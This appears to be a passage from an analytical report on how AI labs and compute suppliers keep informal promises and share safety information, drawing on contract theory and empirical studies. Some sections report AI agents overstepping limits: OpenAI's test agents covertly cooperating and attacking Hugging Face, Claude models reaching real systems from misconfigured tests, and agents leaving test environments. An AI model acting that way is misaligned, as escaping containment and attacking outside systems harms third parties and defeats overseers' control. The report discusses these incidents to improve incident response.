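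The two parties' gains can be added because a regular fixed payment can move them from one party to the other. Suppose that the provider earns only $2 million a month more from the lab than from its next-best customer, while the lab gains $38 million a month over using its next-best supplier. The provider's limit is then $198 million, so it would break its promise to gain $500 million. If the lab raises its payment by $8 million a month, the provider has $10 million a month to lose and its limit rises to $990 million. The lab is still $30 million a month better off than with its next-best supplier. If a lab instead bargains so hard that its supplier earns no more than it would from another customer, the supplier has no reason to protect the relationship.

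The lab's temptation to break its promise also depends on who owns the machines. Suppose that a batch of computing work is worth $100 million to the lab and $40 million to anyone else, and that the lab has promised to pay $90 million if the supplier does it well. If the supplier owns the machines and the lab breaks the promise, the two have to negotiate a price. In the model, they split the difference between $40 million and $100 million, so the lab pays $70 million and saves $20 million by cheating. If the lab owned the machines, it could keep the output and pay nothing, saving $90 million.

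When the market price jumps, the supplier is the one with a reason to break its promise. If it had promised to accept $70 million and another customer offered $95 million, it could bargain for $97.5 million. A lab that owned the machines would not have this problem, and Baker and colleagues find that bringing a transaction inside one company is an efficient response to widely varying supply prices. Google DeepMind's parent company owns most of the machines it uses, so no outside supplier can demand a higher price for those. But informal promises inside a company can also fail, for instance if the parent promised its safety researchers computing time and then gave it to a product team.

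Jonathan Levin's *Relational Incentive Contracts* (2003) extended this work by showing that, when both parties can see the result, some simple offer repeated every period does as well as terms that change with the history of the relationship. Levin also studied buyers who can see the result but not the effort behind it. In that case, when the relationship is too weak to support ideal incentives, the best informal bonus has just two levels, the highest the relationship can support for a good result and the lowest it can support for a bad one. For example, a lab might promise its supplier a large extra order after a year without a serious lapse and no extra order otherwise. A finely graded scale of rewards would give the supplier less reason to take care, because the relationship can support only a limited difference between the best and worst payments.

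These models assume that each company knows what the relationship is worth to the other, but labs and suppliers often don't know this. A lab may be planning its own data centre, and a cloud provider may have another customer waiting. *Relational Contracts and the Value of Relationships* (2012) examines a case where one party pays another and keeps its own alternatives secret. If the paying party also has the bargaining power, it gains by pretending that its alternatives are poor, so that the other party works hard for a promised reward that the paying party then withholds. A supplier should therefore be careful about doing favours for a lab in return for a promised order if the lab might already have decided to leave.

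### How businesses behaved

The theory shows that informal promises can work for purely selfish companies. In *Non-Contractual Relations in Business*, Macaulay (1963) asked whether businesses rely on them in practice. He interviewed 68 businessmen and lawyers from 43 companies, mostly manufacturers with plants in Wisconsin, and six law firms. He warned that the sample might be badly biased, partly because 17 of the companies made machinery and none made such things as food or textiles.

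Macaulay's interviewees seldom used the law even when it was on their side. A buyer that cancels an order in breach of contract owes the seller its expenses and lost profit. But all ten purchasing agents he asked expected to cancel freely and pay only the seller's major expenses, such as scrapped steel. All 17 salespeople he asked said they often had to accept cancellations. Only five of twelve purchasing agents had ever been in a contract dispute in which lawyers negotiated for both sides, and none had gone through a trial. One said that "you don't read legalistic contract clauses at each other" if you want to do more business.

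Macaulay found several pressures that made companies keep their promises without a court. A salesman and a purchasing agent might have dealt with each other for five to 25 years. Some buyers sent report cards to their suppliers' top management, and purchasing agents gossiped about bad suppliers at trade meetings. Companies sometimes held shares in their suppliers or customers, or shared directors with them. Several of these pressures act on particular employees, who have to face an angry customer or explain a bad grade to their boss. A model that treats each company as a single decision-maker leaves out these personal pressures.

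The law still mattered to these businesses. Macaulay observed that a company's legal position could affect a negotiation even if nobody mentioned it, because demanding a right is different from asking for a favour. So although his interviews show how rarely businesses went to court, we can't infer from them how they would have behaved without courts.

Brown, Falk and Fehr (2004), in *Relational Contracts and the Nature of Market Interactions*, tested whether informal promises hold without a court by controlling who enforced agreements in a laboratory market. Some participants acted as firms that offered pay, and others as workers who chose how much effort to provide. In one version, the experimenters enforced the agreed effort, as an ideal court would. In a second, nobody enforced it, but a firm could recognise a worker and make them another offer. In a third, participants' identification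 numbers changed every round, so no one could build a relationship.

Without enforcement, firms and workers who could recognise each other formed long relationships. Firms stopped dealing with workers who gave low effort, and Brown and colleagues found that this threat had a powerful effect. In the successful relationships, firms shared the gains generously and workers gave high effort from the start. With enforcement, most trades were one-off, and firms and workers did not care whom they dealt with. In a later experiment where workers were scarce and could easily find another job, relationships also formed and raised effort.

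The market ran for fifteen rounds. If every participant had been selfish and had expected the others to be selfish, cooperation should never have started. A likely reason it did is that some people return fair treatment even when they have nothing further to gain, and selfish players can profit by imitating them until near the end. Companies may have some of the same protection, since some of their staff keep promises out of principle. But the participants were playing for small sums, and people who would give up a few dollars to be fair might not give up much larger amounts.

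Kenyan rose exporters have much more at stake. They sell partly to regular foreign buyers and partly on a spot market, where they take the price of the day. Formal contracts are not available to them, according to *The Value of Relational Contracts*, an early version of a study by Rocco Macchiavello and Ameet Morjaria. When the spot price rises, an exporter can earn more by selling roses there that it had promised to a regular buyer. In another early version, Macchiavello and Morjaria (2010) used this potential gain to estimate what a relationship is worth. Suppose, using invented prices, that an exporter has promised a buyer 500,000 roses at 20 cents each and the spot price rises to 30 cents. If it still delivers to the buyer, it gives up $50,000, so the relationship must be worth at least that much to it. The method applies the condition for keeping a promise in reverse, using a known *c*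 (here $50,000) to find a minimum for the value of the future.

The published version of *The value of relationships* (Macchiavello and Morjaria, 2015) used the violence that followed Kenya's December 2007 election as a further test. *Electoral Violence and Supply Chain Disruptions in Kenya's Floriculture Industry* (Ksoll, Macchiavello and Morjaria) found that the violence cut flower exports mainly because workers could not or did not come to work. With fewer roses to sell, exporters had to decide which buyers to disappoint. Deliveries were highest in relationships of middling age and lower in both new and old ones. If only the value of the relationship mattered, exporters should have looked after their oldest buyers best, because *The value of relationships* found that relationships become more valuable with age.

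Macchiavello and Morjaria explain this by reputation, which they define as the buyer's beliefs about how reliable the seller is. An exporter has little to lose in a new relationship. In a somewhat older relationship, the exporter has something valuable to protect and the buyer is still judging its reliability, so a delivery during a crisis can impress the buyer. A long-standing buyer already trusts the exporter and will not think much worse of it for missing a delivery during riots. Buyers did not give up on Kenya, and sales returned to their previous volumes the next season, according to a summary by the American Economic Association.

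If labs and suppliers behave in the same way, a supplier will make its greatest effort in an emergency for a lab it has served for a few years and still wants to impress. Anthropic's agreement with Volta would then be among the weaker ones, because Volta had only just launched. The study is encouraging because the companies in it gave up immediate income to keep a promise that no court would enforce. But a rose buyer knows within days whether the flowers have arrived, and can replace a lost shipment with next week's.

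### What carries over to compute

The compute market has some of the features that make informal promises work. Five companies own most of the world's AI hardware and only a handful of labs buy capacity on the largest scale, so the same companies repeatedly make large deals with each other. Suppose a provider serves four labs, earns the hypothetical extra $20 million a month from each, and would lose all four by betraying one. The largest gain it would forgo to keep its promise then rises from $1.98 billion to $7.92 billion, which is more than the $5 billion it could gain by studying one lab's weights.

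Reputation only has this effect if the other labs hear about the breach and can move elsewhere. The purchasing agents Macaulay studied gossiped freely, but a lab that has lost its weights may tell no one, because the news would alarm its own customers. Shortages also weaken the threat, because a supplier that loses one lab can rent the same machines to another at about the same price, so *v* − *u* is close to zero. Macaulay describes a shortage after the Second World War, when sellers were rationing goods and buyers had to build up goodwill with them. In a shortage, a lab has a stronger reason to keep its promises than its supplier does.

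Long take-or-pay contracts also protect a supplier that breaks an informal promise, because the lab usually cannot leave the contract over it. If a lab owes its provider ten years of payments regardless, the provider would keep earning *v* for 120 months after breaking a promise, and only then start losing $20 million a month. At a *d* of 0.99, a dollar 120 months away is worth about 30 cents today, so the limit falls from $1.98 billion to about $590 million. Labs that keep placing new orders can respond sooner. For example, a supplier that broke a promise to Anthropic could lose Anthropic's short-term orders within months. SpaceXAI will have more reason to treat Anthropic well from early 2027, when the 90-day exit in their agreement becomes available.

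The value of a model can change faster than the value of the relationship that protects it. According to Baker and colleagues, an informal agreement holds only if the parties would keep it at every possible outcome, so it must withstand the largest temptation, not just the average one. Breaking the promise might be worth $500 million to a provider in most months, but $5 billion in the month after the lab finishes a breakthrough model. The promise would then fail when the lab most needed it. Rapid progress also helps the lab, because a stolen model loses much of its commercial value once several competitors have better ones. This reduces what a thief can gain from any single theft, though the model may still be dangerous in the hands of criminals.

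A provider that competes with the lab is more tempted to steal from it, but owning shares in the lab reduces that temptation. If a theft reduced Anthropic's value by $50 billion, Amazon's stake of roughly 9% would lose about $4.5 billion in value. A supplier loses orders over a theft only if the lab traces the theft to it, but Amazon would bear this loss even if nobody found the culprit.

Much of the everyday cooperation between labs and suppliers easily meets the condition. Suppose a provider promises to call the lab within an hour of any suspicious login. Keeping the promise might cost the provider $50,000 a month in night staff and cause it some embarrassment. The lab will often find out whether the call was late, because the same incident leaves traces on the lab's own systems. If the provider is late once, the lab can complain, watch how it handles the next incident and reduce its orders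 if nothing improves. The same is true when a lab promises to warn its supplier before a hazardous test, as long as the supplier can find out about tests the lab didn't disclose.

The lab's threat to leave may deter theft of its model weights, but once someone has copied them, carrying out the threat does not get them back. The condition compares only the provider's gain and loss, not the lab's. A provider could have a good reason to cheat for $2 billion even if the lab stood to lose $50 billion. In theory the lab could pay the provider more to keep its promise, as in the example of the extra $8 million a month, but it would have to do so before it knew how large the temptation would become.

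Macaulay's interviewees relied on trust partly because a default was seldom disastrous. Buyers could usually test the goods, and they often ordered from two or more suppliers so one failure would not stop the assembly line. He expected businesses to want detailed, enforceable contracts when a default could do serious harm, as when airlines buy aircraft. Model weights are more like aircraft than ordinary goods in this respect. Using several suppliers protects a lab against late delivery, but it makes theft easier because each additional supplier that runs the model holds another copy that someone could steal.

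A provider's promise also depends on employees who face their own temptations. Suppose that a technician earns $2,000 a month more at the provider than she could elsewhere. With a *d* of 0.99, her job is worth 99 × $2,000 = $198,000 more to her than any other. If a foreign intelligence service offered her $5 million for the weights, she would gain far more by selling them than by keeping her job, unless her conscience or the risk of prison stopped her. The provider may have billions of dollars of future business to protect, but almost none of that money is hers. The provider can therefore credibly promise only its own conduct, such as whom it hires, who may enter the room alone, and how quickly it calls the lab if something goes wrong.

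## How labs and suppliers share safety information

Suppose that at 2 a.m. an administrator at a cloud provider notices a login from an unfamiliar address to the servers that hold a lab's model weights. The provider has promised to call the lab within an hour. The administrator has to recognise that the login is suspicious, and then someone has to decide whether to tell the lab. That person might be a security manager who wants help quickly, or a lawyer who wants to know whether the provider is at fault. The warning also has to reach someone at the lab who can act on it, for example by changing the passwords, which the provider's usual contact in the purchasing department can't do.

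The provider will care who else hears about the login. If the lab's engineer isn't allowed to share the login's address with the lab's other cloud providers, an intruder who is attacking all of them gains time. But if she can tell anyone, the incident could end up in the news, and the provider could share less next time. Her response also depends on how much detail the provider gives her. She can check the lab's own records within minutes if she has the address and time of the login, but a message like "We have seen some unusual activity" gives her nothing to search for.

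The Frontier Model Forum is an industry nonprofit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Its paper *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of communication. Information sharing is a continuing, usually voluntary exchange of knowledge, such as a monthly meeting where security teams compare attackers' methods. Incident reporting is formally notifying an authority after an event that meets set criteria. Incident response is the urgent work of containing an incident, such as when a supplier's administrator calls a lab's engineer at 2 a.m. The Forum says that companies respond better if they have rehearsed their procedures and already know the outsiders they will need. For example, an administrator who has met the engineer at monthly meetings will probably call her sooner.

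### When a recipient can believe a warning

Some information is easy to believe because the recipient can check it. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes two common assumptions in economic theory. Models of verifiable disclosure assume that the sender can withhold information but can't lie, while models of "cheap talk" assume that the sender can lie without a direct penalty. Server logs that nobody can alter come close to verifiable disclosure. A provider with clean logs would gladly show them, so a lab that asks for the logs and doesn't get them will suspect that they show a problem. The lab can draw this inference only if it knows there is something to ask about.

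Many safety statements are closer to what game theorists call cheap talk. Suppose a lab tells its supplier that an AI agent has left its test environment. Only the lab knows the incident's severity, which is equally likely to be any score from 0 to 100. The supplier wants its response to match the severity, so it would disconnect more machines at 60 than at 20. The lab wants a response suited to a score ten points lower, because disconnected machines delay its work. If the supplier believed any number it heard, the lab would report 50 when the true score was 60. The supplier would expect this and add ten, the lab would then report 40, and soon the supplier could learn nothing from exact numbers.

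Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, showed that the sender in such a situation can still convey which of several ranges the truth lies in. Here the lab can credibly use two words, "minor" for a severity up to 70 and "serious" for anything above. The supplier responds at the middle of the reported range, which is 35 for "minor" and 85 for "serious". At a severity of exactly 70, the lab would like a response of 60, which is 25 points from both, so either word suits it equally. Below 70 it prefers the response to "minor", and above 70 the response to "serious", so it has no reason to lie.

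A scale with three or more ranges would not work. The lab is indifferent between two neighboring ranges at their boundary only if the lower range is 40 points wider than the upper one, which is four times the gap between what the two companies want. Three ranges would have to be at least 0, 40 and 80 points wide, which adds up to more than 100. A smaller gap would allow more ranges.

| Gap between the responses the two companies want | Most ranges the lab can credibly distinguish |
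|---|---|
| 25 points or more | 1 (its words carry no information) |
| 10 points | 2 |
| 5 points | 3 |
| 1 point | 7 |

"Minor" is vaguer than "serious" because the lab has a reason to play incidents down. "Minor" covers 70% of the scale, so the supplier learns much less from it. This vagueness also hurts the lab. The supplier gives an incident with a severity of 5 a response of 35, and in the standard version of the model the lab would do better on average if the supplier could believe its exact score.

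If a lab wants the supplier to keep the machines running whether or not they are safe, its assurance that they are safe gives the supplier no information, as Wolitzky (2024) explains in *Cheap Talk*. He also notes that communication can always turn out to be uninformative, even between companies with similar interests. If the supplier ignores every message, the lab has no reason to choose its words carefully, so the supplier is right to ignore what it says.

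The example covers only one warning. In practice, the supplier often learns later how serious an incident was, and a lab that called a serious incident "minor" will find it harder to reassure anyone the next time.

### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

In March 2025 the Forum's members signed a voluntary agreement to share safety information. The six participants are Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, so the three largest cloud groups have a regular channel to the labs they supply. Nvidia, Oracle and the neoclouds do not take part. Even at a member company, the people who receive a warning may work on AI models and would have to pass it on to colleagues who run the data centres.

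The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists what members may share: weaknesses in models, such as jailbreaks (inputs that get around a model's safeguards); dangerous capabilities, such as help with biological weapons; and threats from people trying to access or manipulate a model without permission. Threats matter most to a compute supplier because they include attempts to steal model weights. A member may use what it receives only for listed safety and security purposes, such as detecting attacks or repairing its own systems. For example, Microsoft could use a warning from Anthropic to search its network for the same attacker, but not to design a better rival to Claude.

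Members of the Forum decide what to share, so a company that shares nothing breaks no obligation. The limits on how members use shared information are more binding because the companies signed them, although the Forum's public descriptions include no penalty for breaking them. A lab would also struggle to prove that a competitor's engineers had used its warning to improve a product.

Members have used the agreement to exchange security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, from February 2026. In May the Forum added that this had led to concrete security improvements at member companies, but it gave no figures and described no particular incident. The Forum also has an interest in presenting its own programme well.

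Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reported that the three companies were sharing information through the Forum to detect adversarial distillation, in which someone trains a model on the answers of another company's model to copy its abilities. All three lose money from this and none is to blame, so their interests are closely aligned and the theory predicts that they will talk freely. Their cooperation is weaker evidence that a lab would tell Google or Microsoft about its own failure.

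### Early access through Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic let several of its suppliers use Claude Mythos Preview, an unreleased model that it feared could make large cyberattacks more likely. The launch partners in this programme, Project Glasswing, included Amazon Web Services, Broadcom, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia (Anthropic, 2026). Fortune (2026) reported that they would use the model for defensive work, such as finding flaws in their own software, and share what they learned. Anthropic promised to share its own lessons so the whole industry could benefit.

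A supplier can learn more from using a model than from hearing the lab describe it. If Anthropic had only announced that Mythos was dangerous, a cloud company might have taken the warning for advertising. With access, its engineers could try the model on their own code. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), roughly 50 initial partners found more than 10,000 security flaws of high or critical severity within about two months. Some of the affected software probably runs the machines that hold Anthropic's model weights, so both companies benefit when the supplier fixes it, though the supplier may be less willing to tell Anthropic how long a flaw had existed.

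The binding part of Glasswing mostly concerns who gets access. Anthropic controls access, and each of the about 150 organisations it added in June had to meet its security requirements. It has since replaced the programme with three levels of access, and existing members move to the level called "Specialized Access". Anthropic's promise to share what it learns would be much harder to enforce, because Anthropic decides which lessons are worth sharing and which are too sensitive.

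### The OpenAI and Microsoft safety board

OpenAI and Microsoft set up a joint deployment safety board to review AI systems before release. According to a New Yorker investigation, summarised in Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, Microsoft tested OpenAI's unreleased GPT-4 on Bing users in India in 2022 without the board's approval. OpenAI had reportedly advised against the test. The test first became public in 2024, when a former OpenAI researcher described it to the New York Times. Microsoft initially denied that the test had used GPT-4, then confirmed that Bing had used an early version of the model without the board's prior review.

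If this account is right, OpenAI knew enough about the plan to object, so the companies had shared the important information before the test. But OpenAI could do little to stop the test. Microsoft had access to the model and owned the search engine, so it could start without OpenAI's help. OpenAI could have threatened to stop cooperating, but it relied on Microsoft for money and computing power.

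It is unclear whether any contract obliged Microsoft to wait for the board's approval. If one did, OpenAI might have had a claim, but it would have had trouble showing that a limited test had caused it any loss. Without such a contract, the approval requirement depended on both companies choosing to respect it.

### Notification after the Hugging Face attack

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and code. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. OpenAI concluded on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that the agents were probably its own. Until then, Hugging Face had to investigate without an explanation from the company that held the agents' records.

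The Center for AI Safety's *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* describes an earlier sign of trouble, a service outage on 4 July that alerted OpenAI to unauthorised activity by its agents inside the company. A warning that day would have given others a week's notice. But OpenAI did not yet know that the agents would attack anyone outside, so it could only have sent a general warning, and most recipients would have had little to look for. A supplier that carried the agents' traffic might have made better use of the warning by watching for unexpected connections.

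Some notices took much longer. ABC News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026) includes a report by Transluce, a lab that evaluates AI systems, about failed attempts to hack a Canadian government website on 28 May and 9 June. Transluce told the Canadian government on 28 September, four months after the first attempt. The attempts resembled earlier activity that Transluce had traced to OpenAI's agents, but it did not confidently attribute them to those agents. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the company had not disclosed incidents as quickly as it wanted. In Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic Investigate Tens Of Thousands Of AI Incidents*, he attributes the delay to the enormous volume of activity logs and the need to work with the affected organisations.

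Reporting laws don't reliably fill this gap. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes that California officials said the Hugging Face attack did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI notified EU authorities, but EU rules don't require an independent investigation. Even when a lab notifies a government, its suppliers may not be told.

In response to the attack, Anthropic reviewed its own security tests and found three cases in which Claude models had reached real organisations' systems from misconfigured test environments. The Korea Times' *Top tech companies urge global response against AI cyber threats* (2026) notes that the tests were supposed to keep the models away from real-world systems. Several labs that had incidents during tests in 2026 used the same evaluation contractor, Irregular. A shared contractor may notice a mistake in one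 client's test that could also affect another client, but its duty of confidentiality to the first may prevent it from explaining the problem to the second.

Anthropic found its three cases of misconfigured tests only when it looked for them after the Hugging Face attack, so it had nothing to share before then. A warning after the first misconfigured test could have let the other labs check their own settings and might have prevented a later incident, but someone would have had to examine the test records sooner. A warning from OpenAI on 4 July might have prompted that.

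Hugging Face was the target of the attack and Irregular provides evaluations, so neither case involves an ordinary relationship between a lab and its compute supplier. A compute supplier should be easier to notify, since it already has a contract with the lab and staff who know the lab's engineers. But it may be slower to admit a mistake, because the lab could demand compensation or place its next order elsewhere.

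### Why companies hold back

If Anthropic tells Google, which is both a supplier and a rival, that a new model can find a dangerous kind of software flaw, Google also learns how far Anthropic's research has progressed. The Forum's rules forbid commercial use of such information, but an engineer who has read it could still be influenced by it when working on Google's own models. Large companies can restrict a warning to a security team that does not work on AI models. A neocloud with a small staff would find this harder, but it usually has no competing model, so it has less use for the information.

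Competition law also limits what rivals may discuss. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law on agreements that restrain trade, would apply if competing companies used a safety discussion to coordinate prices or output. Amazon, Google and Microsoft compete with the labs they supply, so their conversations with a lab can raise the same concerns as those between two labs.

Technical warnings carry little antitrust risk. The US competition agencies, the Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission, said in 2014 that properly designed sharing of cyber threat information was unlikely to cause antitrust problems. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* explains that the agencies meant information such as signs of an attack and defensive measures, not prices, customers, costs or strategic plans. Discussing a model's capabilities or release date is riskier. Anthropic could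 safely give Google an intruder's network address, but if it told Google that a safety problem had delayed its next model by two months, Google could change its own release plans.

But Google also rents machines to Anthropic, and its cloud staff may need to know that some of those machines will stand idle for two months. Anthropic could tell the people who plan data-centre capacity and ask them not to tell Google's model developers. Or it could give them the dates without the reason, which would protect its plans but leave Google unaware that there was a safety problem.

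Companies have had less official guidance since December 2024, when the agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors. *The "Safety" Cartel*, from aicentral, reports that the agencies asked for comments on a replacement in February 2026 but had not issued one at the time of writing. It also describes an argument that Project Glasswing could break the Sherman Act because its members share sensitive technical information and get exclusive access to a powerful model.

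Several AI companies and commentators have asked for more legal certainty, and some want an antitrust exemption. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, replied in September 2026 that "regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that the combination could protect established companies from new ones. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, offered to meet any frontier lab with a specific concern. Most of the experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption, though many wanted the agencies to publish guidance. One said that industries have often used safety as an excuse for standards that harm competition.

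These disputes are mainly about whether labs may agree to slow down together, so they give a company little reason to withhold a warning about an intruder. Guidance from the agencies would not remove the legal risk entirely, because private companies could still sue and the guidance would not bind a court.

A company may also worry that its own warning will be used against it. If a provider admits that it left an administrator's account open, the lab can use the admission as evidence in a claim. Receiving the warning also creates a risk for the lab, because a company that ignored a warning looks worse in court than one that knew nothing. Lawyers on both sides may therefore prefer a phone call to an email. A call is quick, but it leaves less for investigators to examine later.

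The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 removes some of this risk. It protects companies from liability when they share cyber threat information for a cybersecurity purpose, and includes an antitrust exemption and privacy rules, according to *Expiration of Critical Cyber Information Sharing Law Creates Confusion*. The law lapsed on 30 September 2025. Congress has since extended it until 11 December 2026, MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reports. The House of Representatives has passed a bill that would extend it through 2035. The law is well suited to warnings about a hacker's network address, but it is less clear whether it would protect a lab that reports its model misled its testers.

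Customer privacy is a different problem, because the evidence may include data from people who had nothing to do with the incident. A lab's records can include a patient's medical questions, and a supplier's network logs can include traffic from other customers. Often the two companies need to share only an account number, a time and a network address. When the evidence is in the conversation itself, such as a hacker's instructions to a model, the lab can describe the method without sharing the text, but the supplier has to trust the description. Privacy rules and the design of cloud systems also limit what each company can see.

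### Narrow reports and neutral intermediaries

Companies could agree on a short form for urgent warnings. It might give the time of the event, the machines involved, the network address or file to look for, and the name of someone to call. None of this reveals how the lab trains its models or when it plans to release them. The recipient can check most of it against its own records instead of relying on the sender's honesty. The form might offer only two or three levels of severity, because finer ratings wouldn't be credible from a company that wants to play an incident down.

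A short form also allows a company to send a warning before it understands what happened. The Frontier Model Forum cautions that reporting deadlines can produce unreliable reports if companies are expected to have found the cause by then. The first message could list only what to check, and a full explanation could follow weeks later. Early warnings will sometimes be wrong, and if the supplier punishes every false alarm, the lab will wait until it is certain, by which time an intruder may have stolen the weights.

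Labs and suppliers could also decide in advance how widely to share each kind of result. The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY24 FY25* (2025) describes a scheme for tests of whether AI models could help someone cause biological harm, which separates what a company should tell the public, share only with a trusted network of experts, and keep private. In a similar scheme for compute, a lab might say publicly that it runs hazardous tests, tell its supplier's security team when the next one will take place, and keep the details of the model's abilities private.

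A neutral organisation could collect reports and pass on the lessons without naming the company involved. In August 2026 an alliance led by Nvidia, with more than 120 member organisations, proposed such a body, the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* lists confidential reports, prompt notice to affected organisations and independent governance among SAFE's draft principles. No single vendor would control its findings. Such a body could suit a lab that doesn't want to report its failures to a forum that includes its competitors.

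SAFE would also collect near misses, such as an agent that tries to leave its test environment and fails. Companies rarely publish these because nobody was harmed. They can still be useful, since another lab or supplier may be running the same test with weaker barriers. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs expects near misses to be the most valuable reports. Companies would have to volunteer them, though an independent evaluator working inside a lab might notice some that its staff had missed or chosen not to report.

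The existing bodies are less independent of the companies they serve. The Forum plans to try sharing information with non-members, starting with other frontier AI companies, so a neocloud that only rents out machines may have to wait. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are also planning a safety standards body without government oversight that they hope to launch by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Google would help run it while supplying Anthropic with chips and competing with both other founders.

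Removing names from incident reports protects a company less when there are only a few labs. If a report described an agent escaping a test on a very large cluster of Google's chips, readers could infer that the incident involved Google or one of a handful of its customers. An intermediary also adds a step between the person who notices a problem and the person who can stop it. Intermediaries can help companies learn from past incidents, but a provider that sees an intruder on a lab's servers should still call the lab directly.

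## Whether written terms strengthen or weaken trust

A supplier that has promised to call a lab about a suspected intruder could put the promise in a contract. The lab could then enforce it, but the written duty might also change how the two companies treat each other. Researchers disagree about whether contracts weaken or strengthen trust, as *How Contracts Influence Trust and Distrust* (Lumineau, 2017) explains. Some see contracts and trust as substitutes, because a supplier takes a detailed contract as a sign that the lab expects it to cheat, and goodwill fades. Others see them as complements, because a contract makes clear what each company owes and limits what it can lose, so each can trust the other with more.

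### How a contract can damage trust

Suppose two competitors agree not to use a cheap manufacturing process because it harms the environment. If they only give their word, each year without cheating gives their chief executives more reason to trust each other. If they sign a contract, each can attribute the other's good behaviour to fear of a lawsuit. Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Doing Away with Lawyers* uses this example to explain experiments that Deepak Malhotra and Keith Murnighan published in 2002. Participants decided whether to trust another player, and some could use contracts. Binding contracts produced cooperation while they lasted, but trust fell once the experimenters took them away. Non-binding contracts did less harm to trust, because players gave each other the credit for cooperating. Similarly, if a supplier reports incidents only because a contract requires it, the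 lab learns little about what the supplier would do in a case the contract doesn't cover.

Contracts that nobody can enforce may still affect what people do. *Are non-binding contracts really not worth the paper?* (2006) describes an experiment with one-off deals, in which participants traded more when contracts bound nobody than when they bound some of the players. Standard game theory predicts no trade in the first case and full trade in the second.

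Penalties can also change how people understand a duty. *Braiding* (Gilson, Sabel and Scott, 2010) describes an experiment in which day-care centres began to fine parents who collected their children late. More parents came late, apparently because they now saw the fine as the price of extra care. In experiments closer to business, pay was generous and effort was high when people had only trust to rely on. Both fell once people could arrange a fine for poor performance. *Braiding* also cites an experiment by Iris Bohnet, Bruno Frey and Steffen Huck in which people were less honest at intermediate levels of enforcement. Security clauses may well be in this range, because a lab that suspects a theft has some chance of proving it in court, but often not a good one.

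Gilson and colleagues argue that much of the harm from heavy penalties comes from the parties learning less about each other. American courts generally find only one party in breach, and that party pays damages and can also lose valuable rights under the contract. So a supplier that asks for two more weeks to replace faulty locks may give the lab grounds to end the contract. If the supplier stays silent to avoid that risk, the lab doesn't hear about the locks, and the supplier never finds out whether the lab would have been reasonable.

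Whether a penalty clause damages trust depends on what it penalises. Suppose a contract fines a supplier $10 million for every security incident, and the lab would discover one in four unreported incidents. Reporting an incident costs the supplier $10 million, while hiding it costs $2.5 million on average, so the supplier has a financial reason to stay silent. If the contract instead fines the supplier $10 million only for hiding an incident, reporting costs nothing and hiding still costs $2.5 million on average, so the supplier has a financial reason to report. These figures are invented and leave out the embarrassment of reporting.

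### How a contract can support trust

Companies that mean well can still disagree about what they promised. A provider may think that "promptly" means by the end of the week, while the lab thinks it means within the hour. Hadfield and Bozovic (2012), in *Scaffolding*, found that companies in innovative industries seldom relied on courts, much like the manufacturers Macaulay interviewed in the 1960s. But the innovative companies relied heavily on formal documents and legal advice to plan and manage their relationships. Hadfield and Bozovic argue that the companies did this because the documents help both sides agree on whether someone has broken a promise. A lab that can tell a breach from an honest misunderstanding is less likely to punish its supplier by mistake.

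Some experiments also support the view that written terms strengthen trust. In *After the deal*, Mislin, Campagna and Bottom had participants negotiate an employment contract and then carry it out. Informal talk that built trust encouraged people to put more into the agreement, and so did a contract with adequate payments tied to later results. Gilson and colleagues also cite work by Sergio Lazzarini, Gary Miller and Todd Zenger, who found that low-cost contracts help cooperation when the parties are unlikely to deal with each other again. A lab and a supplier are in that position near the end of an agreement they don't expect to renew, when the prospect of future business no longer gives them a reason to keep informal promises.

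The best-known evidence from real companies is Poppo and Zenger's *Do Formal Contracts and Relational Governance Function as Substitutes or Complements?* (2002), which used survey data on companies that bought information services. Managers with more customised contracts also relied more on trust, shared information and close collaboration, and Poppo and Zenger linked this combination to better performance. *Revisiting the Interplay between Contractual and Relational Governance* (Cao and Lumineau, 2015) pooled 149 studies covering 33,051 relationships between organisations. Greater use of contracts was associated with more trust and stronger relational norms, meaning shared expectations about how partners should behave.

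Zenger's university announced the 2002 study under the title *Empirical research shows contracts form the basis for trust in business relationships*, but a correlation cannot show that contracts create trust. Trust may come first, because companies that know each other well can more easily write a detailed contract. The size of a deal could also produce the correlation. Suppose contracts have no effect on trust, and researchers survey 100 large deals and 100 small ones. Among the large deals, 80% have detailed contracts and 80% have high trust, because both companies send lawyers and experienced managers. Among the small deals, both figures are only 20%.

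| Type of contract | Large deals | Small deals | Deals with high trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed | 80 | 20 | 68% |
| Simple | 20 | 80 | 32% |

A survey that ignored deal size would find twice as much trust among companies with detailed contracts. Researchers can adjust for size if they measure it, but they can't adjust for every difference between deals. Surveys may also miss companies that quarrelled over their contract and stopped dealing with each other. Pooling 149 studies makes the estimate of the correlation more precise but doesn't remove these problems.

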